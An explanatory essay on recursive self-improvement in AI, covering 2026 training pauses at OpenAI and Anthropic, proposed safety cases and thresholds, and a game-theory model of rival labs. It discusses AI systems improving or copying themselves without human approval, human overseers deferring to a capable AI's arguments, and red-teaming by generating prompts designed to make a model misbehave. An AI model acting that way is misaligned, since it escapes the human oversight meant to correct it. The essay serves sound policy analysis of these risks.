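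A review before release would come too late for some problems. In September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It had already paused some training that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

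Since then, OpenAI has argued for a written justification before such training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes moving towards *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Writing a safety case for an open-ended system therefore presents much the same difficulty as writing a list of changes.

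On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This wait directly slows recursive improvement because it delays when a new model can help build the next one.

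People still direct research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI systems do a growing share of it. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, and AI systems run experiments that people direct. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. On those figures, AI help added about 0.8 of a year's progress.

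METR called this estimate substantially uncertain. Salvaggio is also sceptical because Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. The estimate still matters for judging how useful human approval is, because reviewers have to keep up with faster work.

Besides speed, human overseers face the pressure to defer to the AI system. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program, people may find it much harder to reject a very capable AI system's arguments for its successor.

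### Where routine development ends

Any special rule for recursive self-improvement needs a threshold at which it starts to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has a project on the subject. In the first article in its series, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

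Conitzer writes that a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 struggled to settle the first of these questions. If a process counts when AI speeds it up and people still do some of the steps, companies had already crossed the line. If it counts only when people do nothing, a company could stay below the threshold by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. The group was supposed to list conditions for going ahead, and its suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that an AI system wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because the participants were imagining different outcomes.

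*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) mentions a simpler limit. An international group of scientists called for a "red line" under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Taken literally, this would rule out agents that update their own memory unsupervised, as many ordinary products do. A workable version would have to specify which improvements it covers and what a person must understand before approving them.

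*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's plan, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each agreed level of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check. It wants shared rules partly because a company that pauses alone can fall behind, and it says its own pause hurt it competitively.

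### Whether anyone should build them

Jeff Clune, who helped collect the stories of digital evolution described earlier, co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI. He gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He thinks the benefits, such as cures for all diseases, will probably outweigh the risks. He believes people will build such systems anyway, so those who care about safety should take part. He also argues that open-ended methods can make AI safer.

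The third reason has the clearest practical support. In Rainbow Teaming, a program keeps generating varied prompts designed to make a language model misbehave, so that developers can find and fix its weaknesses. A fixed list of test questions would miss problems that its writers hadn't thought of. But the search can be open-ended while the model under test stays the same, so developers can get this benefit without building a system that freely rewrites itself.

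Conitzer doubts a more ambitious version of the idea, in which AI takes over all research on alignment (making AI systems do what people want). People would still have to build the system that does this research, and that would be their last alignment work. If they got it wrong, nobody would be left to correct it. This objection doesn't apply to tools like Rainbow Teaming as long as people decide what to do with the results.

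Clune's first reason depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The possible benefits and losses are both enormous, and he doesn't explain how he weighs them, though he says he takes the risks extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them. One person assigned to Conitzer's working group drew the opposite conclusion from similar concerns. He declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable set of conditions for going ahead.

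His second reason, that someone will build these systems anyway, depends on how much extra risk each additional project creates.

### A game between two rivals

Conitzer analyses this as a game in which two companies or countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each project causes expected damage *r* to both players. Two projects cause expected damage of 2*r* if the risks add up, but only *r* if they don't add up at all, as would happen if either all such projects were safe or all were disastrous for the same reason.

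The table shows what one player receives.

| Damage | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the risks are additive, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. At *r* = 1/4, both players start and both are better off. At *r* = 3/2, neither has a reason to start. At *r* = 3/4, each does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In this model, this Prisoner's Dilemma occurs whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. An agreement that penalises starting could prevent it. At *r* = 3/4, any penalty above 1/4 would be enough.

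In the last row, by contrast, a player does better by holding back if the rival holds back, because 0 is better than −1/2. If the rival starts, the player does better by starting too, because the danger already exists and starting at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Both outcomes are stable, so the players need to trust each other but don't need penalties.

Conitzer compares this case to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well do the same. He thinks they could fall into this by habit, if they had always lit small candles safely and then found only large ones on sale. AI companies are similarly used to pressing ahead because earlier systems were less dangerous.

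Clune's argument that someone will build these systems anyway holds in the last row of the table but not in the row above it, where a second project does more harm than good even to the player who starts it. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these two cases. If a second project added half as much damage as the first, then at *r* = 3/2 a player whose rival had started a project would do slightly better by starting one too, getting −1.25 instead of −1.5. The model also leaves out Clune's hope that a careful developer can make everyone's projects safer. If joining reduced the damage from the rival's project, that would strengthen the case for joining.

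A player may not know what the rival will do. When the risks don't add up, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival starts is below

1 − 1/*r*.

At *r* = 3/2 this is one in three, so even moderate suspicion is enough to make a player start. At *r* = 10 it is 90%, and a player should hold back unless almost certain that the rival will start. Most people at the event thought *r* was much greater than 3/2. If they are right, companies could hold back with much less assurance about each other than talk of an unstoppable race suggests. But nobody knows the value of *r*, and Conitzer considers it impossible to call recursive self-improvement safe while people don't understand its risks.
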